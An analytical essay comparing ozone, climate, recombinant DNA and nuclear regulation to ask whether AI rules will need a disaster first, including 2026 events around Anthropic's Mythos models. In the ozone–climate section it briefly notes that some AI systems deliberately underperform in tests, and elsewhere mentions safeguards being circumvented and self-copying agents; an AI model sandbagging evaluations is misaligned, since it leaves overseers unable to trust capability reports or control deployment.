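# Scientific warnings and disasters as triggers for regulation: what ozone, climate, biotechnology and nuclear power suggest for AI

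## What makes governments act on a risk, and why AI writers cite these four cases

Governments regulate some dangerous technologies after scientists find evidence of a harm that has barely begun, and others after an accident. Political scientists study this difference as part of agenda setting, the process by which a problem becomes one of the few that officials are seriously working on. The timing matters to people in AI governance (the effort to control the risks of artificial intelligence through law, treaties and company policy) because many of them expect the worst harms to come from systems more capable than today's. If governments act only after a disaster, rules for those systems will come late, perhaps too late to help.

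Writers on AI often cite four precedents. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has assessed the science of global warming for governments since 1988. At Asilomar in California, in 1975, biologists agreed on safety conditions for experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Nuclear regulators and diplomats wrote new rules after the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. These cases appeal to writers on AI because specialists understood each technical danger before the public did, the dates are on record, and the outcomes differ enough that people on opposite sides can each find a case that supports their view.

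Here, a government acts on a risk when it adopts a binding rule, meaning a law, regulation or treaty obligation. Guidance and voluntary pledges don't count because they don't constrain anyone.

### How a problem gets a government's attention

Much of the vocabulary comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on health care and transportation policy and published *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* in 1984. He started from the older "garbage can" model of how organisations decide things. In that model, as Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises it, problems, solutions, participants and chances to decide often exist independently and combine in unpredictable ways.

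Kingdon described three streams that run side by side through a political system. In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something the government should fix. In the solution stream, specialists develop proposals, sometimes for years before anyone has a use for them. The politics stream includes the public mood, changes of leadership and the positions of interest groups. The three may briefly coincide, making major change possible. Kingdon called this period a policy window, and he called the people who try to push a favoured proposal through before it closes "policy entrepreneurs".

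Thomas Birkland, who led the work of making Kingdon's ideas about sudden events measurable, studied the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Congress had been deadlocked over oil-spill legislation for fourteen years when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989. In *After Disaster*, Birkland credits public outrage at the visible damage with ending the deadlock. The legislative work was already well under way, but until the spill Congress had been able to put the problem off.

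On Kingdon's account windows open in two broad ways, which Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, sets out with the original passages. An indicator can move: the unemployment rate rises, or a health statistic worsens, and somebody claims that a problem exists. Or a focusing event can strike, a sudden occurrence that draws public and official attention. So Kingdon never held that only disasters bring problems to notice. Kingdon did think that indicators often fail to speak for themselves, and that problems "need a little push". The push might be a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. (Kingdon's example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of American medicine.)

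Birkland thinks the list groups together things that work differently, and keeps only the crisis or disaster. Birkland defines a potential focusing event as one that is rare and harmful, affects a specific community, and becomes known to elites and the public at the same time. It is called "potential" because nobody can tell how focal an event was until its effects have played out, and Birkland's own studies allowed two years for that. An event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but it doesn't guarantee policy change. People then argue over what the event meant. Some rush to attach their proposals to it, while others try to slow things down until the downsides of acting become clear. Large events become symbols from which each side draws its own lesson, as with Chernobyl in the AI debate.

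De Leo's *Data Matters…Sometimes* describes a similar contest over indicators. Organised interests compete to have their preferred statistic adopted as the measure of a problem, so a measurement also needs advocates.

### Indicators, near misses and disasters

AI writers usually frame the choice as one between scientific warning and disaster. Three categories fit the history better.

From here on, "indicator" means a measurement, prediction or test result that points to a danger before it has caused serious harm. Kingdon uses the word more broadly, to include measures of harm already done, such as crime rates. A near miss is an incident that exposes a serious hazard but does little physical harm. A disaster causes large and visible harm.

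Dividing cases into warnings and disasters misplaces at least two famous ones. The ozone hole was a set of readings from instruments in Antarctica, though people often speak of it as the crisis that produced the Montreal Protocol. Three Mile Island released very little radiation and killed nobody at the time, but it regularly appears beside Chernobyl in lists of nuclear disasters. If both count as disasters, nearly every rule that people mention in this debate seems to have needed one. If we sort the cases by physical harm instead, governments agreed the ozone treaty in response to a measurement, and American regulators made the nuclear reforms after 1979 in response to an accident that hurt almost no one.

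Part of the confusion comes from conflating the kind of evidence with the amount of attention it gets. An indicator can capture the public's imagination much as an accident does, and the ozone hole did. It was a focusing event in Kingdon's loose sense, a symbol that caught on, but not under Birkland's definition, because no community had yet suffered visible harm at a particular time and place. People who disagree about whether regulation took a shock or only science may therefore be describing the same episode.

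The AI term "warning shot" is ambiguous in the same way. It roughly means an event that makes a larger future risk vivid. Some writers use it only for harmful incidents. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* uses it for events that could persuade people who are waiting for more evidence, "often by causing less-than-existential harm", so harmless events can also count. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* counts the chatbot ChatGPT as a good warning shot, because people who had assumed computers could not talk that way found themselves talking to one. ChatGPT's release was a capability indicator, meaning that it showed what an AI system could do. The same essay proposes that a warning works only on people who already know what evidence would convince them, recognise it quickly when it comes, and can see a next step to take. This is close to Kingdon's point about the solution stream,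 applied to individuals.

### Whether AI will need a disaster first

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), published by the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, makes the fullest recent argument that AI regulation will probably require a crisis. It argues that durable regimes "rarely emerge through foresight alone". Much of its case concerns present-day politics. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and has no incentive to bind them by treaty when it could regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspection by outsiders who would need access to confidential model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI system. Middle powers worry about losing access to the technology, so they are reluctant to adopt strict rules. The paper argues that a crisis could break this deadlock by shortening the time for decisions,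 weakening those who can block them, and making coordination look like the solution. It recommends that governments prepare treaty texts, shutdown procedures and safety institutes with formal emergency mandates beforehand, because crises "frequently produce governance of some kind" and the kind depends on preparation.

The paper's historical support is thinner than its political analysis. It asserts that Chernobyl "catalysed" agreement on nuclear safety norms, but its detailed case studies are the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic. Because all three begin with a crisis, they can show why some responses to a crisis go better than others, but not how rarely foresight succeeds. That would require cases in which experts gave warning and no crisis had yet come.

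According to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, some people in the AI industry hold a blunter version of the same belief. He said that the chief executive of one AI company had privately called a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case, "because that would get governments to regulate" (NDTV, *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*). The remark is second-hand and the executive is unnamed, so it is evidence of what one well-placed person expects of governments, but hardly evidence of how governments act. In the same interview, Russell advised governments to set acceptable levels for each type of risk now.

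The most direct reply is *Warning Shots: A Theory*, an August 2026 post by David Scott Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal who, according to Common Dreams, also founded Evitable, a non-profit that educates the public about AI risk. Krueger argues that people who expect governments to act only after a disaster are comparing AI with the wrong things, or using a bad "reference class". In the usual precedents, politicians could wait for an accident because their own lives were not clearly at stake. He says a single AI accident could kill everyone, including leaders, and there is no guarantee that a smaller one would come first. Leaders who understood this would treat AI the way they treat a possible war with a rival power. Krueger prefers to compare AI with nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments understood before anyone had detonated one. After the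 Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both professed to want complete nuclear disarmament but disagreed about the details.

The argument explains why a record built from oil spills and reactor accidents might mislead. But it depends on leaders realising the danger, which is the point in dispute, and the nuclear comparison is evidence both for and against it. Governments that foresaw the bomb's power took it seriously long before they showed any restraint. They responded by building it, and disagreement about details was enough to prevent disarmament.

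Commenters emphasized the first of these difficulties. One argued that most people's beliefs about such things are emotional and change when something visceral happens, and that people learn little from history and even less from abstract predictions. In a separate discussion about AI agents that copy themselves across the internet, another reader called even that too abstract and expected politicians to act only after many deaths or great economic damage. But the first commenter thought a concrete, well-founded scenario might have the same effect as an accident, because a warning has to be visceral but doesn't have to describe a real event. Krueger's post also lists slower routes to political will that don't require a catastrophe, including job losses and growing public concern.

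Another doubt about relying on accidents is how much people would learn from one. According to *Will there be warning shots?*, when an AI system misbehaves unexpectedly, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without working out exactly what went wrong. The page is part of If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for halting the race to superintelligence. An air-crash investigation ends with a cause and a repair, but an AI accident might leave governments alarmed and with no clear idea what to require.

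### What four crises can and cannot establish

A comparison of historical crises written for AI governance readers tries to get beyond single examples. It takes up Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, ozone depletion and COVID-19 and asks when a warning shot leads to an international agreement. It uses the term broadly, so that communicating a potential harm counts as well as suffering one. The four cases are well documented, have fairly clear boundaries, come up often in AI governance discussions, and differ in how much cooperation followed. From them the comparison draws five conditions that make an agreement more likely:

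- An institution with technical expertise and diplomatic standing already exists and can bring states together quickly.
- The cause of the harm is beyond serious dispute.
- The harm crosses borders, so that several countries have a direct stake.
- Political incentives favour cooperation, or at least do not block it.
- Somebody has a workable technical or policy response ready.

Chernobyl and Three Mile Island offer the clearest contrast, because fallout from Chernobyl crossed Europe while Three Mile Island remained an American problem. COVID-19 suggests that scale of harm is not what matters most, since it did not produce the strongest treaty of the four. It did enormous harm in every country, and the World Health Organization already existed, but states still needed more than three years to negotiate the Pandemic Agreement of 2025. The agreement has no direct enforcement authority, does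 not include the United States, and left the terms for sharing pathogens unresolved. Disputes over whether the virus came from nature or a laboratory also soured relations between Washington and Beijing.

The five conditions are discouraging for AI. If an AI system helped to crash a financial market, investigators might argue for years over whether to blame the model, the company that deployed it or an attacker. No international body for AI has the combination of expertise and convening power that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 1986. However, the comparison covers only international agreements and does not address whether AI warning shots will happen. Its conditions are meant as a rough guide, since they overlap and depend on accidents of politics.

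That caution is right, and it applies to every argument from these precedents. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and four cases show at most four of those combinations, so many different subsets of the conditions would fit the history equally well. The cases also can't establish how likely a warning or disaster is to lead to a treaty. Two of the four, Chernobyl and the ozone hole, led to a binding treaty within about two years. Even if the four cases were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 7 to 93 per cent.

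The four cases are not a random sample. Writers know them because something memorable came of them, or conspicuously failed to. Suppose that scientists give 100 credible warnings and 5 lead to binding rules, while 10 disasters happen and 5 of those lead to binding rules. Someone who read only about the successes would find five of each kind and conclude that warnings and disasters work about equally well, even though a disaster was ten times as likely to produce a rule. The selection can also make warnings look less effective than they are, because a danger that regulators dealt with early and quietly doesn't become a famous case. The cases can still refute universal claims. One binding rule that came before serious harm is enough to show that a disaster is not necessary for regulation, and one disaster that produced no rule shows that it is not sufficient.

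### The AI record from April to August 2026

AI now has a short record of its own. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead of releasing it generally, Anthropic gave it to dozens of organisations so that they could repair their systems first, under an arrangement called Project Glasswing. *After Mythos*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), recounts that within days senior federal financial officials had met the heads of major American banks to discuss the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested it. Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, according to the law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic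 risk caused by AI models*.

All of this was a capability indicator. Officials responded quickly but made no new rule. ARI stresses that Anthropic held back voluntarily and that little would reliably compel the next developer to do the same.

Legislators have, however, already passed some binding rules without waiting for an AI disaster. California requires large developers to assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and regulators can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover from 2 August 2026. CMS judges the Californian duties fairly light, with a maximum fine of $1 million per violation and no ban on releasing a dangerous model. It is still unclear how much these laws restrain developers.

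The US government took stronger action in June, after Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on the 9th. By the 13th, the Commerce Department had ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using them, after officials reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, 2026). Anthropic took both models offline to comply, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, discussed the "unprecedented" controls in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

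The order did not last. Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that the government gave some American companies access to Mythos on 26 June. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review of the national security concerns, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, expected both models to return to their users.

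So a government took two leading AI models off the market within four days, based on an indicator. That is hard to reconcile with the view that only deaths will move officials. It is weaker evidence for lasting regulation, because the directive applied to one company, covered who could use the models but not how developers should build or test them, and lasted less than three weeks. The government was probably able to act so quickly largely because the executive branch didn't have to persuade a legislature or a foreign government.

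The Hugging Face incident, named after a platform where developers share AI models, also seems to have been a near miss. In the August post, Krueger counts it among the "less harmful warning shots". Krueger thinks that such events, together with deliberate efforts such as public statements on AI risk, can draw enough attention without a catastrophe, but cites no binding rule that resulted from this incident.

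## Ozone and climate: acting on scientific measurements

The recent AI record covers only a few months, while the ozone and climate records cover decades of government responses to scientific warnings. Governments have now phased out nearly all the chemicals that destroy ozone. They copied many of the ozone institutions for climate, but carbon dioxide emissions kept rising.

### The 1974 prediction

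Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of the usual two. Most of it lies in a layer high in the atmosphere, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that can damage DNA and cause cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that manufacturers first used in refrigerators and later in spray cans, insulating foam and electronics. They aren't flammable or toxic, and they are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down.

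Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out where that stability leads. In *Nature* on 28 June 1974, they argued that CFCs drift upwards for years until, at 20 to 40 kilometres, strong ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom. Two reactions follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A little chlorine can destroy a great deal of ozone because each cycle of reactions leaves the chlorine unchanged. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then loses it to a free oxygen atom. This produces two molecules of ordinary oxygen and frees the chlorine to react again. The cycle stops when the chlorine reacts with something else, such as methane, though a further reaction can release the chlorine.

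Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere. Even if emissions stopped growing, concentrations would climb to 10 to 30 times their 1974 level. Because the gases take so long to rise, any damage would keep getting worse for some time after emissions fell. If governments waited to act until they saw ozone disappear, further loss would already be unavoidable. But this was still only a prediction, because nobody had yet observed any loss.

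### The aerosol ban and its limits

DuPont, which owned about half of American CFC capacity and a quarter of the world's, asked legislators to wait two or three years for better science. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) recount in *There's Money in the Air* that the company also warned of damage to an industry worth $8 billion a year and employing 200,000 people. Oregon banned CFC sprays anyway. In 1975 the consumer-goods company Johnson Wax said it would stop using CFCs as propellants, and others followed.

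Congress then lowered the standard of proof. A 1977 amendment to the Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate a substance if it "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger health, according to *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* by Richard Benedick (2005), later the chief US ozone negotiator. The agency did not have to show that any ozone had been lost. Federal agencies announced a ban on most CFC aerosols on 17 March 1978 (Singer, *Chlorofluorocarbons Are Banned in the United States*, 2023), and it began to apply on 15 October (press release listed in EPA's *Ozone Depletion*). The announcement came less than four years after the prediction and about seven years before anyone published a large measured loss of ozone.

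The American ban on CFC sprays was also the easiest rule to make because, by Benedick's account, consumers had already abandoned them. The EPA proposed extending the controls to other uses in 1980, but the proposal made no progress. The National Academy of Sciences, which had been predicting an eventual ozone loss of about 16 per cent, cut its estimate to 2 to 4 per cent in reports of 1982 and 1983. The Reagan administration disliked new regulation, and the public had lost interest. European companies went on selling CFCs for sprays. By the mid-1980s, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the American ban. The predicted ozone loss was enough to bring about a rule for a use that people could easily give up, but support for broader controls faded when the estimates fell.

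### How much the ozone hole mattered

A working group of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) started drafting a treaty in 1982, before anyone had reported a hole in the ozone layer. Its members could not agree on limits, so they proposed a framework convention, which sets up cooperation and leaves limits to later protocols. Governments adopted it as the Vienna Convention on 22 March 1985. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) reports that a group including Canada, Sweden and the United States also proposed a companion resolution calling for negotiations on a protocol.

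The hole became public eight weeks later, on 16 May (EBSCO, *Researchers Discover a Hole in the Ozone Layer*). Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985) reported in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen considerably, and suggested that chlorine was responsible. By 1984 the ozone layer over their station at Halley was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades (UKRI, *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*). Benedick puts the drop at about 40 per cent from the 1960s.

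Computer models had suggested that ozone would change very little for at least another decade. Satellites had recorded the decline, but nobody had noticed. Benedick says the satellites' software threw out readings that fell too far below the models' predictions, but according to the National Academies, scientists hadn't analysed the data yet.

Formal negotiations opened in December 1986. The United States wanted a freeze followed by cuts of perhaps 95 per cent, according to a summary in the Reagan Library (2024). Governments settled for less in the Montreal Protocol of 16 September 1987. They agreed to halve CFC production and consumption from 1986 levels by the end of the century, with more time for developing countries, and to freeze halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers. They also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that did not join. Only about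 15 companies made the chemicals, by one count that the Stimson Center cites, so a country that stayed out risked losing its suppliers and its export markets.

Benedick, who attended the talks, disagrees with the many accounts that credit the hole with this result. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, for instance, describes governments as spurred on by its discovery. During the talks, most scientists regarded the hole as an anomaly that might have natural causes. Thirty years of records showed no significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes, where most people live, and measurements of ultraviolet light at ground level had gone down. The negotiators were working from forecasts. UNEP's *Ad Hoc Scientific Meeting to Compare Model Generated Assessments of Ozone Layer* (1987) reported to them that the main models gave similar answers for each proposed set of controls, and that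 every option examined would still allow some depletion.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before they had the evidence on what caused the ozone hole. An Antarctic expedition announced its first results about two weeks later. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international scientific review, established that CFCs and halons were responsible. It also found that ozone had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent over the northern hemisphere.

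Benedick's testimony is good evidence about the arguments negotiators used, but weaker evidence about why their governments had become willing to negotiate seriously. Maxwell and Briscoe think the hole broke the political stalemate in 1986, even as scientists argued over it, because a "hole" frightened people in a way that a declining trend could not. *Science backs the politically correct*, India Environment Portal's review of a book by the political scientist Karen Litfin, describes her related argument that competing bodies of knowledge were themselves a source of power in the talks.

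The ozone hole probably made the treaty stronger or earlier than it would otherwise have been. It can't explain why governments had already called for a protocol, or why the United States had already banned aerosols. Even if the hole was decisive, it was still an indicator. The measurements had their clearest effect after 1987, when proof of the cause led governments to agree in London in 1990 to replace the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out.

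### What DuPont had, and when

Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont's chemists had identified several replacements for CFCs by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive. The company stopped funding the work in the early 1980s, when regulation no longer seemed likely. The comparison of four crises therefore gets the order of events partly wrong in its claim that DuPont had already developed profitable alternatives and that these turned the treaty's most important opponent into a supporter.

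In June 1986 two DuPont scientists began testing what rising CFC production would do to ozone, and found significant losses in almost every scenario. They and their allies also expected strict American rules if the industry did nothing. That September DuPont announced its support for international limits. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin margins. The replacements might sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies could make them. Before the treaty, DuPont's replacements were still unfinished, and they would become profitable only if governments restricted CFCs, because customers would not pay the higher prices while they could still buy the old products.

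DuPont promised to stop making CFCs only after the treaty. The critical case study *Du Pont* quotes a letter of 4 March 1988 in which the company's chair told senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. The Ozone Trends Panel reported later that month, and DuPont promptly announced a complete phase-out. Its officials said that substitutes for key uses were still at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. One promising solvent had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals.

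Maxwell and Briscoe regard 1986 as the turning point and 1988 as an acceleration. That seems right, but it doesn't support the claim that substitutes were readily available. The prospect of a rule helped to win industry support, which in turn helped to produce the rule.

### Two years or fourteen

Writers on AI also disagree about how long this took. One, who works on both climate and AI governance, says governments negotiated the Protocol within two years of scientists accepting the evidence. According to the comparison of four crises, it took 14 years to get from warnings to agreement.

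The Montreal Protocol was signed 13 years and two and a half months after Molina and Rowland's paper, and exactly two years and four months after the ozone-hole paper. The first interval is 14 years only if counted from 1973, when two other scientists first proposed that chlorine could destroy ozone in a chain reaction. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) puts the formal talks at nine months.

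After a credible warning, governments took 13 years to sign a treaty and just under four to adopt a national rule. The two-year count measures how fast they moved after a shocking observation, with a framework convention already in place. Even that is slow compared with the five months governments needed for two nuclear conventions after Chernobyl. The two-year account also wrongly implies that scientists had settled the cause before the treaty was signed, when they did so six months later.

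### Why similar tools did less for the climate

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) came partly out of the ozone talks. In the summer of 1987, Benedick suggested that the United States propose a formal international body to assess climate science, like the one ozone negotiators were using. Some officials who had tried to weaken the ozone treaty liked the idea because they expected it to give governments more control over the science. Some environmentalists opposed it for the same reason.

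The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990. In 1992 governments adopted a framework convention on climate change, again without specific limits. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions cuts for industrialised countries, but the United States never ratified it. American politicians objected that China did not have to make cuts, as Perlo (2025) recounts in *After Paris*. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country must submit a pledge and update it every five years, but each chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it.

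Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about 75 per cent higher in 2024 than in 1990. The treaties may still have helped, since early scenarios projected warming of 4 to 7°C by the end of this century and current expectations are nearer 3°C. But *Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by a climate campaigner, gives much of the credit to China's expansion of clean energy. The American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026. Earlier that month, President Trump had also ordered withdrawal from the IPCC and the 1992 convention.

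The most obvious difference between climate and ozone is the number of people who have to change. Governments could control CFCs by regulating a handful of chemical companies, but almost everyone burns fossil fuels. CFCs were also a small part of the price of a refrigerator, so even an expensive substitute hardly affected buyers, and the companies that made CFCs could sell the substitute. Florian Jehn points out in a 2026 essay on the two treaties that an oil company has little left once it gives up oil.

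This affected how hard companies fought. Ozone regulation also had organised opponents. Benedick's team once came across an official European negotiating instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. But CFC producers could eventually profit from the change. The trade penalties used for ozone are also harder to copy for climate, because governments could list the products that contained CFCs, whereas making almost any traded good involves fossil carbon.

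Two later episodes help separate these explanations because they happened under the ozone treaty, with the same institutions and penalties. Methyl bromide is a pesticide that destroys ozone. Jehn describes how American farmers lobbied for exemptions and delayed its phase-out by years, although substitutes turned out to be fairly easy to find. The treaty's design alone was therefore not enough to overcome the farmers' opposition.

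The other episode is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which governments agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HFCs replaced CFCs and don't destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. By January 2026, 172 countries had ratified the amendment, including the United States. Governments could evidently agree on binding limits for a greenhouse gas when only a few chemical companies made it and they had substitutes to sell.

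Chatham House cites the Kigali Amendment as proof that preparing a treaty draft in advance speeds up agreement once politics allows it. The amendment does support that claim, but it fits less well with the think tank's view that durable rules need a crisis. Micronesia and Mauritius first proposed the amendment in 2009 and won it after seven years of campaigning, without a disaster to help them.

### What AI writers take from the two cases

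The writer who says the treaty took two years argues that the Montreal Protocol worked because scientists gave policymakers specific indicators to act on. As an AI counterpart, the writer proposes legal capability thresholds that would bar the sale of any model scoring above a set level on a dangerous skill. The writer concedes that such benchmarks would be hard to set because AI changes so fast.

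A bigger problem with the analogy is that governments in Montreal limited how much of each chemical companies could produce, rather than limiting ozone loss or making any rule conditional on it. They used ozone measurements to decide when to tighten the limits. Waiting for ozone loss to reach a threshold before acting would have gone badly. Benedick notes that chlorine over Antarctica more than tripled from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion with no visible effect, and that ozone then collapsed once chlorine passed 2 parts per billion. A closer AI equivalent would restrict something regulators can measure before a model exists, such as the computing power used to train it, and use capability tests to revise the restriction.

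Capability tests are also easier to dispute than ozone readings. Any country with the right instrument could check the ozone over Antarctica, but private companies control most of the information about what their AI systems can do, as Chatham House observes. Some systems deliberately underperform in tests.

Uncertainty about the threshold for catastrophe also makes treaties harder. Jehn summarises the economist Scott Barrett's argument that if governments knew exactly how much pollution would cause a catastrophe, they could divide a safe total among themselves, and each would have reason to keep to its share. When the threshold is uncertain, each government is tempted to assume that it lies at the high end of the possible range. AI developers who disagree about which capability is dangerous face the same temptation.

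Other writers look to the IPCC as a model. The *International AI Safety Report* reviews the evidence on risks from general-purpose AI. Its first edition, written by 96 experts, came out in January 2025, and a second followed in February 2026. The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025 to produce annual summaries. Neither group can make rules or compel a company to hand over information.

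Perlo argues that governments should start on binding AI agreements without waiting for scientists to agree, since climate negotiators did so in the 1990s. The precedent shows that governments can start this way, but the resulting Kyoto Protocol was disappointing. The ozone panels may be a better model than the IPCC. They report to governments that already have binding limits and must review them at least every four years, so a new finding leads directly to a decision about whether to change the rules. An AI panel without such a treaty would have no assurance that anyone would act on its findings.

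Some people doubt that ozone can teach much about AI. When Tom Dlal celebrated the Protocol's anniversary in an online post in September 2024, one commenter called ozone "an exceptionally easy problem", with few factories and simple substitutes. Another replied that AI was also concentrated, in a handful of laboratories in one country, so a temporary pause would not be very hard to arrange. The claim about one country was doubtful even then, and five months later Perlo named both the United States and China as leaders. *Notes from the other existential risk* nevertheless counts only a few frontier laboratories and a dozen or two states that matter, and suggests this might make AI more tractable than climate.

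The reply answers only half of the objection. AI resembles ozone in having few producers, at least for now, but its lack of substitutes makes it more like climate, or worse. DuPont could expect to earn more from replacing CFCs than from selling them, but no AI company has a safer, more profitable product that does everything its most capable model does. *Notes* adds that AI's possible benefits make it much harder to persuade people to accept restraint, whereas nobody ever promised that fossil fuels would cure cancer. If DuPont's change of position was as important as Maxwell and Briscoe believe, the lack of a substitute matters more than the small number of companies.

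### The five facts for ozone and climate

| | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | June 1974: Molina and Rowland's prediction | 1979: a US National Academy of Sciences panel estimates about 3°C of warming if carbon dioxide doubles |
| First binding domestic rule | 1975: Oregon's aerosol ban; March 1978: US federal ban | 1990: Finland's carbon tax |
| First binding international rule with specific limits | September 1987: Montreal Protocol, in force January 1989 | December 1997: Kyoto Protocol, in force February 2005 |
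| Harm done by the time of that treaty | Antarctic spring ozone down by a third or more; small losses elsewhere, confirmed only after signing; no injuries traced to them | Warming of roughly half a degree since the late nineteenth century; no single disaster firmly attributed to it |
| What the rules covered | US: most aerosol sprays. Montreal: CFCs halved, halons frozen, trade with outsiders restricted | Finland: carbon in fossil fuels. Kyoto: six greenhouse gases, with cuts for industrialised countries only |

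## Recombinant DNA: a research pause called by scientists before any harm

Manufacturers had been selling CFCs for more than forty years when Molina and Rowland warned about them. The scientists who invented recombinant DNA warned about the technique almost as soon as they had developed it.

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA with enzymes that leave short overhanging ends, so that fragments from unrelated organisms stick together. They joined a fragment to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own, and put the plasmid into the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which copied the foreign gene as it multiplied. By 1974 researchers had done this with DNA from a frog and a fruit fly.

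The choice of bacterium worried people. *E. coli* lives in the human intestine and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. If a laboratory worker swallowed bacteria carrying a gene from a tumour virus, the gene might spread through the population, and nobody could remove it.

### The 1974 letter

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already given up a plan to put tumour-virus DNA into bacteria. Two years later other scientists were requesting plasmids for the same kind of experiment. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled in Time's *DOOMSDAY*. In April 1974 Berg gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and on 26 July Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to hold off on two kinds of experiment:

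- giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already carry, including new combinations of resistance;
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

They asked researchers to take care in work with other animal DNA, but not to halt it. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to test the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year.

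The eleven signatories admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They had less evidence than the ozone chemists Molina and Rowland, who could calculate how much chlorine would reach the stratosphere. Nobody in 1974 could quantify the chance that a recombinant bacterium would make anyone ill. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

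### How Asilomar replaced the pause

About 150 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide whether to end the research pause. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead under containment that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of containment, from minimal to high. At the minimal level, staff wore laboratory coats and did not eat or smoke at the bench. At the high level, they worked behind air locks and showered before leaving.

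The plan combined physical barriers, such as walls and air filters, with the use of bacteria and plasmids so weakened that they could hardly multiply outside the laboratory. The participants thought these weakened bacteria and plasmids could make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude".

The Asilomar scientists assigned experiments that copied random pieces of monkey DNA in *E. coli* to a moderate-risk laboratory, with filtered vacuum lines and air pressure kept below that of the corridor, and required weakened bacteria as well. They reasoned that DNA from warm-blooded animals, especially primates, was the most likely to contain viruses that could infect people. If a researcher later identified a piece and found it harmless, work on that piece could move to a low-risk laboratory. Experiments with random pieces of frog DNA could start there, unless the animal made a dangerous product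 such as a toxin.

The Asilomar conference allowed much of the work that the letter had asked researchers to defer. Researchers could work with animal viruses in moderate containment. Three kinds of experiment stayed off limits: those using DNA from highly dangerous microbes, those using toxin genes, and those growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make harmful products.

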